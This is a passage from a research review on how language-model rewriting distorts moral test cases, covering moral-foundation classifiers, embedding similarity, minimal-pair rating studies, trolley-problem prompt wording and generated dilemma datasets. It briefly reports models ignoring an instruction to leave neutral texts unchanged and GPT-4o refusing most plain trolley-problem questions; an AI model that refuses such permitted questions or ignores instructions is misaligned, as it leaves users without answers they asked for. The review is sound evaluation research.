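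| Emphasise morality | Revise | 0.18 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Emphasise morality | Rewrite | 0.19 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Emphasise morality | Continue | 0.09 to 1.11 | 0.29 to 0.37 |

With plain requests, rewriting reordered the moral foundations more than revising in 11 of the 12 models, which fits the idea that a model alters more when it regenerates more of the text. Continuing a text produced much larger vertical shifts, and even texts without moral content gained some, mostly about authority and loyalty. Many variants of a case also contain new sentences, although a continuation is not itself a variant, and a model that invents material seems likely to invent moral material too.

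The emphasis request included an instruction to return a text unchanged if the models detected no moral dimension in it. The models still added extensive moral language to neutral texts. Either they detected moral content that the annotators had not, or they did not follow the instruction. Both would be a problem for a researcher who tells a writer model to leave everything morally relevant unchanged.

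In a further test, Greco and colleagues named one foundation and asked the models to make it more or less prominent. The models were much better at intensifying it than diminishing it. When revising, every model raised the scores on request, by 0.20 to 0.70, but the largest reduction was 0.21. Two models, EuroLLM and Aya, slightly raised the scores when told to lower them. If other writer models share this weakness, asking for neutral wording may not remove much moral language.

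Greco and colleagues ran a smaller check with GPT-4o, the model that Sauter and Schirmer used to write their variants. It rewrote texts from one news collection and one Reddit collection. With a plain request to rewrite, the average scores stayed about the same. When asked to emphasise moral content, GPT-4o strengthened it slightly in the news texts, hardly changed the Reddit texts and left neutral texts neutral. Greco and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. They write in the main text that GPT-4o closely matched the smaller models, particularly on these two kinds of request, but note in an appendix that it did not amplify moral content significantly, "contrary to the other models". The description in the appendix fits the detailed results better.

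### Why an average near zero can hide large changes

The vertical shift averages over five foundations and then over thousands of texts, and gains and losses can cancel at both stages. The largest average for plain rewriting was 0.049. Almost the same figure would result if one foundation rose from 0.45 to 0.55 in every text, or from 0.1 to 0.9 in a fifth of the texts with no change in the rest. The second would be much worse for a set of test cases, because a fifth of them would have gained a new moral theme. If other texts had lost a theme, the average could be zero.

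Horizontal shifts cannot cancel in this way, but tiny changes in the scores can produce them, because a swap between 0.02 and 0.03 counts as much as a swap between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a text is only about harm, so the other four foundations score close to zero. Six of the ten pairs are among those four. If a rewrite shuffled them at random, three pairs would reverse on average and H would be 0.3, even though the text was still only about harm. That is higher than any model's average for plain revising or rewriting. The published horizontal shifts could therefore reflect a good deal of real change or very little.

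Greco and colleagues' choice of texts adds to the uncertainty. Of the texts with a moral label, they used only the 13% on which the classifier matched the annotators' labels on every foundation. Some of those matches must have been lucky, with a score that happened to fall on the right side of 0.5. Because a rewrite changes the wording, the classifier may make a mistake on it that it did not make on the original, so some scores could move even if the moral content stayed the same. Scores would tend to fall for the foundations that were present and rise for those that were absent, which can leave the average almost unchanged while changing how the foundations rank.

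A second classifier, MoralBERT, gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Its training data included two of the five collections, yet its agreement with ME2-BERT on the selected texts was moderate, with kappa ranging from 0.54 for authority to 0.67 for loyalty. ME2-BERT matches the annotators on all of these texts, so these figures also measure MoralBERT's agreement with the annotators.

A control would help to separate noise from drift, just as a noise floor does for a flip rate. Researchers could score paraphrases that people had checked and found faithful, then subtract those shifts from the ones measured in the models' output. Greco and colleagues report no such control. Their comparison between models is more reliable, because every model received the same texts and the same classifier scored the results. The abliterated version of Qwen had the lowest horizontal shift for both revising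 and rewriting, but this may be only because it changed fewer words.

### What a foundation score can register

A classifier like this can help find moral language that a writer model has added. If the model changes "told her sister" to "betrayed her to her sister", the loyalty score should rise. A similar check could flag suspicious variants for a person to read, as long as the researcher looked at individual scores as well as averages.

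Moral foundation scores describe what a text is about, but a verdict depends on who did what to whom, and why. "Anna lied to Ben" and "Ben lied to Anna" are equally about cheating, yet a different person is at fault in each. Because each foundation combines a virtue with its vice, rescuing a child and injuring one both count towards care/harm. A tiny edit that reverses the moral meaning of a sentence, like those in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), could therefore leave the scores largely unchanged.

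The scores could reveal little of the drift in Dan's story, a typical test case. Without the sentence about the flatmate's permission, the story is still about an injured neighbour and a borrowed car, so the care/harm score would probably stay high, and nothing in the new version mentions cheating or theft. A deliberate scratch does the same harm as an accidental one, so it might not change the score much either. The word "carelessly" is more likely to change a score because it is openly critical.

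The texts also differ from test cases. A tweet often states an opinion directly, so a classifier can detect its moral content from the vocabulary. A test case describes events and leaves the judgment to the reader, and its most important facts may be in plain sentences such as "she said he could". The low vertical shifts are evidence that small models asked for a plain rewrite do not, on average, make tweets and news texts more or less moralistic, but they provide little evidence about how often a writer model drops a permission or changes an intention.

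### A translated corpus with almost unchanged accuracy

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) tested a newer model on two of the same collections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 51,744 tweets and Reddit posts from English into Polish, with instructions to preserve their tone exactly. Skórski then trained classifiers on the English and the Polish texts and compared how well they recovered the annotators' labels, using AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to a random text without it. For the care label in the Reddit posts, AUROC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Most of the other gaps were also around 0.01 to 0.02.

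The result shows that a program can still learn to tell which posts are about care, but not that each post kept its meaning. The Polish classifier was trained on the translations, so it could adapt to any change that Claude made consistently. A few badly distorted posts among thousands would hardly affect its accuracy.

Skórski's own checks found such posts. Claude Sonnet also reviewed about 200 translations from each of ten subcollections and found errors in 1.5% of them, counting reversed meanings, bad grammar and untranslated passages as errors. At that rate, about 780 posts in the full set would contain an error. In one post, someone asked whether they were wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple, and Claude translated "sleeping with her" using a much cruder Polish verb. The events are the same, but the narrator now sounds contemptuous of the woman, which could easily affect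 the verdict.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports a similar pattern of rare but severe errors in documents that models edited many times. Averages are a poor way to detect such errors, but a test of moral consistency is sensitive to them because it compares cases one pair at a time.

### Two readings of the same distance

Other studies from 2026 use embeddings to measure changes in meaning more generally. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories under three prompts. The average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models changed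 mainly the style and kept the content.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion with the same embedding model in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts with the same comments. The models moved the essays much further than the students did, and mostly in one direction, even when asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

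The two studies disagree largely because they compare rewrites against different baselines. A rewrite can be much closer to its original than to a random text and still change more than a careful human editor would. For test cases, the human editor is the more relevant comparison because a minimal pair requires a small, controlled edit. However, the distance between two texts does not show whether a morally important fact has changed.

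An embedding might register only a small change when a rewrite reverses an essay's argument, because the topic and much of the vocabulary can stay the same. In one essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and dropped the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but their examples do not establish how often. The expert's comments may also have encouraged some changes to the argument, although the students had the same comments and changed less.

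### Changes in reasons, tone and certainty

Counting specific kinds of words comes closer to measuring what matters in a moral case. When models rewrote the personal stories van Nuenen studied, they used fewer expressions such as "because" and "therefore" and more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize". Each effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation. Both persisted when the models were told to preserve the author's voice, although that instruction reduced many other changes in style.

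Either change could affect a verdict. A narrator who writes "I took the car because she was bleeding" states a reason, but readers have to infer it if the rewrite only places the two facts side by side. "I now realize" suggests that the narrator has thought about what happened and perhaps regrets it, which bears on the narrator's character. Word counts cannot show how often the models removed a reason altogether, since the models may have expressed it in another way.

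Rewriting can shift tone in more than one direction. When the three models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study made general revisions, they increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while the students changed either by less than 5%. By contrast, *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 rephrased medical answers to make them more supportive, the share with a very negative tone fell from 40% to 22%. In a moral scenario, the same softening might make an injury seem less serious.

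Findings about style do not transfer reliably from one kind of editing to another. Van Nuenen found that rewriting reduced the share of function words, such as "the" and "of", which means the share of content words rose. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a large fall in the share of content words for a different set of edited documents. The texts and instructions differed, so a researcher cannot assume that a writer model will alter test cases the way it altered essays or memoirs.

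Instructions also affect how certain a text sounds. According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), recent GPT versions add qualifications to research papers only when asked to check the claims, not when asked just to polish the text. If the same happens with stories, an instruction to check a variant for accuracy could itself cause drift, for example by changing "Dan knew that an ambulance was outside" to "Dan may have known".

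## Experiments in which a few changed words alter the verdict

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its moral importance. Psychologists have long relied on this, changing a few words in a story to see whether people judge it differently. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 62 such moral stories from four papers. The stories vary in whether a death is a means of saving others or a side effect, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the person acting also benefits. Adding or removing a clause can often change any of these.

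### Thirty rewordings rated by people and models

In August 2025, Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to such changes as people do. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, they took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had closely matched people's. They reworded each one to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. In one item, they changed a person's reason for cutting off a local elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him".

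The researchers recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original items or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers warned participants that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors. They gave four models the same instructions, along with some example ratings, and had each model rate every item ten times. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

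The table gives average ratings for the original and the reworded version of six items.

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| cut off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| found a briefcase and tried to locate its "owner" → "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
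| "took a shortcut" → "ran" on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| drove "an hour" → "a second" out of their way to pick up a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

Across all 30 items, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. People's average rating crossed between the ethical and unethical sides of the scale for eight items, while GPT-4o-mini's did so for none.

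The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was at least 0.97 on the original items and between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. People rated nearly all of the original items at least two points from the middle of the scale, so a model could closely match their ratings just by distinguishing good deeds from bad ones.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded items correlated at 0.99 with its ratings of the originals, compared with 0.54 for people. The difference from people was smaller for Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83), and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate analysis, both models still responded to the rewordings differently from people.

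Human readers may also miss a small change. One reworded item describes helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" instead of across it, as in the original. People still gave the reworded item an average rating of 1.76, and their ratings varied far more than for the original. Some participants probably interpreted it charitably, but others may have read it as the familiar good deed.

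### Why text similarity does not measure moral sameness

Replacing "an hour" with "a second" changed people's average rating by 0.13 points, while replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully", an edit about as small, changed it by 3.95 points. Changing one letter in "shame" changed it by 3.42 points.

A score based on shared words would therefore be misleading. The two versions of the beard sentence share 12 of their 13 words. Suppose a writer model instead produced "To humiliate an elder from the area, Person X chopped off his beard." This describes the same act as the original but shares only seven of its 13 words with it. Any cut-off strict enough to reject the version with "shave" would also reject this faithful paraphrase.

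Embeddings can capture that "humiliate" and "shame" are related, but all three sentences would probably still score as similar because they share a topic. Researchers who use similarity scores to approve rewritten dilemmas therefore risk accepting a version like the one with "shave".

Keeping edits short is still useful because a reviewer is less likely to overlook something when examining three changed words than when comparing two whole stories.

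### What the ratings mean for automated checking

If a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rate the original and the variant separately and kept every pair with similar ratings, the pair about convicted prisoners would pass easily. Schröder and colleagues did not test the easier task of having a model view both versions side by side and list the differences.

The same insensitivity can give a judge model a misleadingly high score on an invariance test. If the model gives "wrongfully" and "rightfully" convicted prisoners the same rating, its verdicts will probably also stay the same through a good deal of drift, even though the cases differ.

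GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the 30 items with newer models, which may well detect more of the changes. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test that altered some well-known cases and included o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In one of the original cases, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. When the text instead stated that the parents had consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work.

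Those models apparently answered the familiar version of the dilemma instead of the one in the prompt. A writer model with the same tendency might put the refusal back into the story while rewriting it, although Soffer and colleagues did not test this.

Models can also react too strongly. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people on a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm. When a variant spelled out the consequences, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models' answers reversed completely. Answers from some GPT-4 and Claude models also reversed completely when "sleepless nights and anxiety" was added to the same dilemma. A change in a model's verdict therefore measures how much a case has changed no better than a similarity score does.

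These experiments don't show how often writer models make such changes. Schröder and colleagues deliberately chose rewordings that would alter the meaning, so the proportion that mattered to people reflects that choice. Writer models are also unlikely to mistype a single letter. They are more likely to make an error like Claude Haiku's, which reversed the conclusion of a student's essay while correcting its grammar.

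### The Moral Stories contrast set

An earlier experiment used many more edits, but on a much older kind of model. *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset by Emelin and colleagues, contains seven-sentence stories. Three sentences give a social norm, a situation and a person's intention. The other four describe an action that respects the norm, an action that violates it, and the consequence of each. The researchers built a classifier on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it to label actions as moral or immoral. It reached 99.8% accuracy.

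*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024), a four-week final project for a course on AI alignment, tested a similar RoBERTa classifier on a contrast set, a collection of slightly altered stories from the dataset. Fitzgerald designed most of the edits to leave the correct label unchanged, but 188 changed the facts of a story so that the label should reverse. Accuracy fell from 99.55% on the original test to 51.58% on those 188. The abstract gives slightly different figures, 99.8% and 51%, because it combines results from two classifiers.

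The classifier, which chose between two labels, kept its old answer about half the time. Its accuracy was lowest when the edit changed an object (26% on 23 edits) and highest when the edit changed the setting (71% on 35). In one object edit, a child gives classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The grammar and most of the words stay the same, but the child is no longer encouraging anyone to smoke.

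Some edits were as short as three to five words, but others were much longer. In one story, Lori takes a relaxing beach holiday. Fitzgerald added 16 words in three places to make an obviously different case, in which Lori leaves a newborn baby at home and returns to find it dead.

Some of the new labels are also debatable, and the accuracy figure depends on one person's view of what each edit did. In another story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail, and the dataset labels the call immoral. Fitzgerald made the nail "rusty" and relabelled the call as moral. A rusty nail may justify a tetanus injection but hardly an ambulance, so a classifier that still labelled the call immoral may have been right.

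Fitzgerald also wrote 328 edits meant to change only the tone, not the label. Each had to pass an imagined courtroom test, in which two witnesses could plausibly use the original and new wordings to describe the same event. Accuracy was 77% when the new wording explicitly described an action as moral or immoral, and 59% when it only implied this.

The published examples show that people can introduce drift too. In one, Murray gets down on the ground and holds out a hand for a cat to sniff, and the edited version says he does so "provocatively" and "threateningly", which makes it a different act. In another, Pauline tells a friend that the friend's cookies taste terrible, and the edit adds that she wants to help. Fitzgerald acknowledges that such hints can imply different circumstances, which may explain the lower accuracy. So some of the classifier's supposed errors were probably false inconsistencies.

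For one part of the contrast set, Fitzgerald had ChatGPT swap the characters' genders or names in 324 stories. The classifier labelled all of them correctly, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT altered nothing important. The same classifier missed about half of the changes that Fitzgerald had made on purpose, so it could easily have missed accidental ones.

### A finding about principles that depended on the question

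Small changes outside the story can affect the verdict as much as changes inside it. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it kills one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. Accepting the one death is usually called the utilitarian answer, because it minimises deaths.

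In a study reported in 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl gave OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o a prompt that mentioned the trolley problem by name without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no. They found that o1-mini gave the utilitarian answer more often than GPT-4o. Since o1-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, they concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

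In March 2026, Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt, collecting 100 answers for each version. With the original wording, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and no 17% of the time, and it refused or gave no clear answer the other 69%. When the question was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered yes 99% of the time, and the other three models did so at least 97% of the time.

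The original finding was based on how often each model answered "yes", and a refusal lowers that rate as much as a "no" does. GPT-4o therefore seemed to have a principle against sacrificing one person for many, but it had mostly refused to answer.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the phrase "Should I", which asks for advice and may trigger a model's safety training. The phrase can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-4o answered yes every time when Himmelreich replaced the mention of the trolley problem with a full description of the situation. Himmelreich reports no other change, so the prompt still asked "Should I pull the lever?" The refusals seem to have required both the request for advice and the lack of a full description.

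The version with the full description is also better evidence about GPT-4o's view. Someone could consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible without saying that anyone should do it, so even the small edit from "should" to "permissible" can alter the correct answer.

The finding about the footbridge held in a weaker form. When the prompt described the situation in full, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing the person in 71% and 43% of answers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. With the original prompt, however, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and said yes only 2%. GPT-4o-mini, which does not use extended reasoning, had the highest rate, saying yes 92% of the time when asked about permissibility. Its answers are hard to interpret, because on the trolley problem it kept answering "Yes" even after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

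GPT-4o's answers also changed when the prompt stayed the same. On March 5, 30% of its answers to the original trolley question were yes, and nine days later the same version of the model answered yes 14% of the time. The rate was stable within each session. A noise floor measured in one session can therefore be too low for a comparison across several days, so it is safer to run a judge model on the originals and variants in the same session.

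### Answer labels and question wording in other models

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar problem in research on which lives a self-driving car should save. They reproduced an earlier study's results for Llama 2, including a preference for saving men over women. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's choices.

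Newer models still have such biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and kept the stories unchanged throughout. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91 on this comparison, where −1 would mean answering no to both questions every time. Most of the effect came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the option printed second.

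Huang found at least one bias of this kind in each of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, although every bias was small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting. Numerical ratings of the two courses of action were much steadier across different wordings and scales. They also agreed well with the decisions the models gave when answering in their own words.

A writer model can introduce these effects if it rewrites the question along with the story, as some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompts required. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model only the story and adding the same question to both versions.

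## Experiments that ask a model to vary one moral feature

In a directional test, the writer model has to change something that matters morally, and the researcher expects the verdict to change as a result. If drift in the rewrite changes the verdict instead, the experiment still appears to have succeeded. Drift is easier to suspect in an invariance test, where the researcher expects the same verdict and a different one suggests that something may be wrong with the pair.

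If T is the effect of the target feature and D is the effect of drift, and the two simply add up, the experiment measures only their sum:

shift = T + D.

A shift of 10 percentage points could come entirely from the target feature. It could also combine 4 points from the feature with 6 from drift, or the feature could have added 14 points and drift subtracted 4. Distinguishing these cases requires a second measurement.

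### Filling in a template

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write variations on the trolley problem, a task philosophers and psychologists used to do by hand. Their collection, OffTheRails, contains 50 scenarios in eight versions each. The versions vary whether the harm is a means to something good or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the main character causes it or fails to prevent it.

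GPT-4 filled in a template instead of rewriting finished stories. It wrote pieces such as an action, the harm the action requires, the good it achieves, and an outside cause that would bring about the same harm. The researchers then joined the pieces into stories. This protects against copying errors, because versions built from the same pieces share sentences word for word.

GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it had to write both in a single completion. Fränken and colleagues therefore generated each with a separate request and supervised that step themselves. They could then derive the other versions without further supervision.

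Separate requests create a new risk, since GPT-4 might describe a worse harm in one reply than in the other. To check the scenarios, a study had eighty people rate how good or bad the events in ten of them were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The study aimed to ensure that mild harms were paired with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. People rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones, and the large benefits 0.69 points better than the mild ones. The ratings also showed no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions, which offers some reassurance. A directional test needs a second measurement like this. However, these ratings cover only how good or bad the events seemed, and an average over ten scenarios can hide a mismatch in one of them.

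### Noor and the park

In one published story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The work will improve the facilities, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love. Fränken and colleagues print three versions, all of which present the harm as a means.

| Version | What Noor does | What would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable harm, act | renovates the park | the residents keep the park |
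| Unavoidable harm, act | renovates the park | the residents lose the park anyway, because of a city mandate for construction |
| Avoidable harm, omission | does not stop a colleague from renovating the park | the residents keep the park |

The two versions in which Noor acts differ only at the end of one sentence, so they are close to a minimal pair. But the city mandate that makes the harm unavoidable also suggests that the authorities want the construction, which makes Noor's decision look approved.

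The omission version changes much more. For Noor to leave something undone, the template needs another source of harm, in this case a colleague. Readers must then consider who is responsible for the renovation and whether it is Noor's place to stop it. Using a stronger model to write the scenarios would not solve this problem, because the second person comes from the researchers' design rather than an error by GPT-4.

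It is also debatable whether the harm is a means. When someone pushes a person off a footbridge to stop a trolley, the plan works only because the trolley hits that person. The renovation doesn't depend on the residents' disappointment, and would succeed just as well if they had another park to go to. By that test, the harm is a side effect mislabeled as a means. If many of the stories are like this, the comparison between means and side effects would be weaker than intended.

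### An omission effect that did not appear

For the main experiment, Fränken and colleagues used ten scenarios with mild harms and mild benefits, because severe harm had overshadowed everything else in their earlier work. One hundred people each read 16 stories and rated how much they agreed that the action was morally permissible and that the main character had intended the bad outcome. The table gives the estimated differences in the ratings, with 95% credible intervals.

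| Comparison | Permissible | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As predicted, people were less accepting of harm when it was a means to an end or when it was avoidable, though both effects were small. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern when they judged the stories.

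Earlier research had found that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of this kind. Their interval for permissibility excludes zero, but in the opposite direction. People found it slightly more permissible for Noor to renovate the park than to let a colleague do it.

Fränken and colleagues suggest that the extra person may be responsible. Failing to stop a colleague may provoke different intuitions from failing to interfere with a runaway trolley. They also point out that their stories don't establish that only the main character can change the outcome. Readers may assume that if Noor turned the job down, someone else would renovate the park. This implied change would make the avoidable harm look almost as unavoidable as the harm in the version with the city mandate. They recommend writing stories in which nobody else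 could plausibly step in.

These explanations are reasonable but untested. The result is equally consistent with people not caring about omissions in such mild cases and with the colleague's presence cancelling out a real omission effect. A version in which Noor renovates the park with a colleague would help distinguish these possibilities, because it would add the second person while keeping the act.

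### From 680 dilemmas to 302

In March 2026, Sauter and Schirmer used a freer method. To build their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, they had GPT-4o rewrite existing dilemmas to stress the consequences of breaking a moral rule, the suffering that breaking it would relieve, or a close relationship with the person who would benefit. They told GPT-4o to keep the two available actions, the number of people and the core outcomes the same.

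They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier collection, MoralChoice, and removed 136 before any rewriting because their measure works only if exactly one of the two actions in a dilemma breaks the rule. According to the original annotators, neither action broke the rule in 65 of the removed dilemmas and both did in 29. In the other 42, the annotators had not agreed on at least one of the actions.

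That left 544 dilemmas. Not every kind of variant was feasible for each one. For example, a dilemma with only one person has no stranger to turn into a relative. After leaving out infeasible variants and reviewing the rest by hand, Sauter and Schirmer had at least one variant for 302 dilemmas. The final set contains 269 variants that stress consequences, 138 that stress emotion and 178 that stress a relationship, and 108 dilemmas have all three. The totals count infeasible variants together with those that failed the review, so they don't give an error rate for GPT-4o.

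The losses were very uneven across types of dilemma. Of the 55 dilemmas about killing, 45 have a consequences variant and 34 have an emotional one. Of the 67 about breaking promises, only 12 have a consequences variant and only 3 have an emotional one. The averages therefore depend heavily on dramatic cases, where a writer model can easily raise the stakes further.

Sauter and Schirmer also ran an automated check on some original dilemmas that they had neutralised, apparently by removing close relationships so that a variant could add one. They used embeddings to compare the neutralised dilemmas with the untouched originals. The average similarity was 0.90, against 0.27 for random pairs, and they concluded that the meaning had survived. Random pairs are an easy standard to beat, as with van Nuenen's rewritten personal stories. The check also did not compare the variants with the cases they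 came from, so it cannot show whether "terrified screams" or an added benefit changed the case.

### Do the stakes stay the same?

Sauter and Schirmer defend their variants as making minimal changes to the text while "preserving the underlying physical consequences". On this view, a clause about consequences only states what the action would achieve anyway, and a vivid description only draws attention to suffering that was already part of the scenario.

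Whether a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" adds morally relevant information depends on the original dilemma. If the dilemma already specifies that more people will die unless someone breaks the rule, the phrase repeats a known fact. If it specifies only that people are in danger, the phrase adds that people would die and that breaking the rule would save more lives than it takes.

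The hostage dilemma falls into the second group. In the original, killing the gang's leader is the only way to save the hostages, but it is unclear what will happen to them otherwise. Gangs often release hostages for money, so a reader might think waiting is an option. The consequences variant adds that the killing could prevent "innocent deaths", which makes waiting look much more dangerous even without the further crimes it also mentions. Even if only physical consequences count, they have changed, or at least the reader now knows more about them.

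The emotional variant of the same dilemma is closer to what Sauter and Schirmer intended. Most readers will assume that hostages are frightened, so the screams add little information about their fate. But screaming and begging may also suggest that the gang is hurting them at that moment, and an action that ends more suffering does more good. Another variant mentions the "trembling hands of a terminal patient". The trembling probably affects only the tone, but "terminal" adds a morally relevant fact unless the original already said that the patient was dying.

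The relationship variant can change more than the relationship, although it seems the safest because it replaces a few words instead of adding a clause. When "a group of hostages" becomes "your family", the danger stays the same, but readers may imagine a different "you". Someone who must decide whether to kill a gang leader to free a group of strangers could be a police officer or a soldier, with some authority to use force, while someone whose family the gang has kidnapped is more likely to be a private citizen. The number of people may also have changed, despite the instruction to keep it fixed, since a family can be two people or ten.

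Some of these differences, such as a special duty to protect one's family, are part of what the relationship variant is supposed to test, but the loss of official authority is not. Researchers could measure the unwanted differences by asking readers of each version how likely the hostages are to die and what job they imagine "you" have. Dafoe and colleagues' placebo tests did the same for countries with nuclear weapons.

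### Shifts in 22 models and 132 people

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. Nearly all were more willing to break the rule in all three kinds of variant than in the original dilemmas, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of any dilemma, so nobody could compare the original with a variant.

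| What the variant stresses | Average words in the story | Shift in models | Shift in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original dilemma) | 36 | | |
| Consequences | 46 | 10 points | 8 points (4 to 13) |
| Emotion | 49 | 6 points | 11 points (4 to 18) |
| Relationship | 38 | 5 points | 12 points (5 to 19) |

The model figures, calculated from the results for each developer, are averages over all 22 models on the 108 dilemmas with all three variants. The figures for people, with 95% confidence intervals, come from the smaller set of 20.

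Random instability probably doesn't explain the models' shifts. It could raise the averages slightly, because a probability near zero has more room to rise than to fall. But models that often broke the rules in the original dilemmas shifted by about as much as models that seldom did. An extra clause alone doesn't seem to be enough to move a model either. The 27 consequences variants about cheating also added a clause, and the average shift was only 0.4 points. However, the models may have been too firmly against cheating for anything to move them.

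Drift remains a serious possibility because it could push every model in the same direction. All three kinds of variant are meant to make rule-breaking more attractive, and the additions in the hostage dilemma also do this. A writer model that overdoes its task will therefore tend to inflate the result. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant changes. Such a control would measure the effect of rewriting itself, but not the effect of a benefit that GPT-4o invented while writing about consequences.

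Shifts in people's survey answers cannot show that the variants were faithful either, because people read the same variants as the models and would also have responded to any added facts. The survey included an instruction not to infer unstated details, but in Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, a similar request to treat a scenario as abstract had little effect.

Sauter and Schirmer observed that people hardly changed their minds when a variant added something redundant, such as emotional details in a life-and-death crisis. This suggests that added information plays a part in the shifts. If variants mostly repeated what readers already knew, the shifts would probably all be small. The larger ones may come from variants that contained new information, or from dilemmas in which people were undecided and a change of emphasis was enough.

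The comparison between people and models is more reliable, because both read the same texts, with the same unintended changes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that most models respond most strongly to stated consequences, while people respond more to emotion and relationships. They suggest that this difference may be partly because the survey asked people to follow their first intuition, which leaves little time to weigh outcomes. The evidence for the models' preference is fairly good, but the three confidence intervals for people overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

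### Pushing the verdict both ways

Using two opposite variants can remove part of the problem. *Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) added contexts to dilemmas about whom to save, using matched pairs that differ only in which group they favour.

The hostage dilemma could have a matching pair as well. One variant would describe the hostages' screams, and the other would describe the gang leader begging for his life in equally vivid terms. Suppose that the intended effect T has the same size in both directions, and that making the story longer and more dramatic has an effect D that does not depend on whose suffering the text describes. Then

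shift with the hostages' screams = T + D,

shift with the leader's pleas = −T + D.

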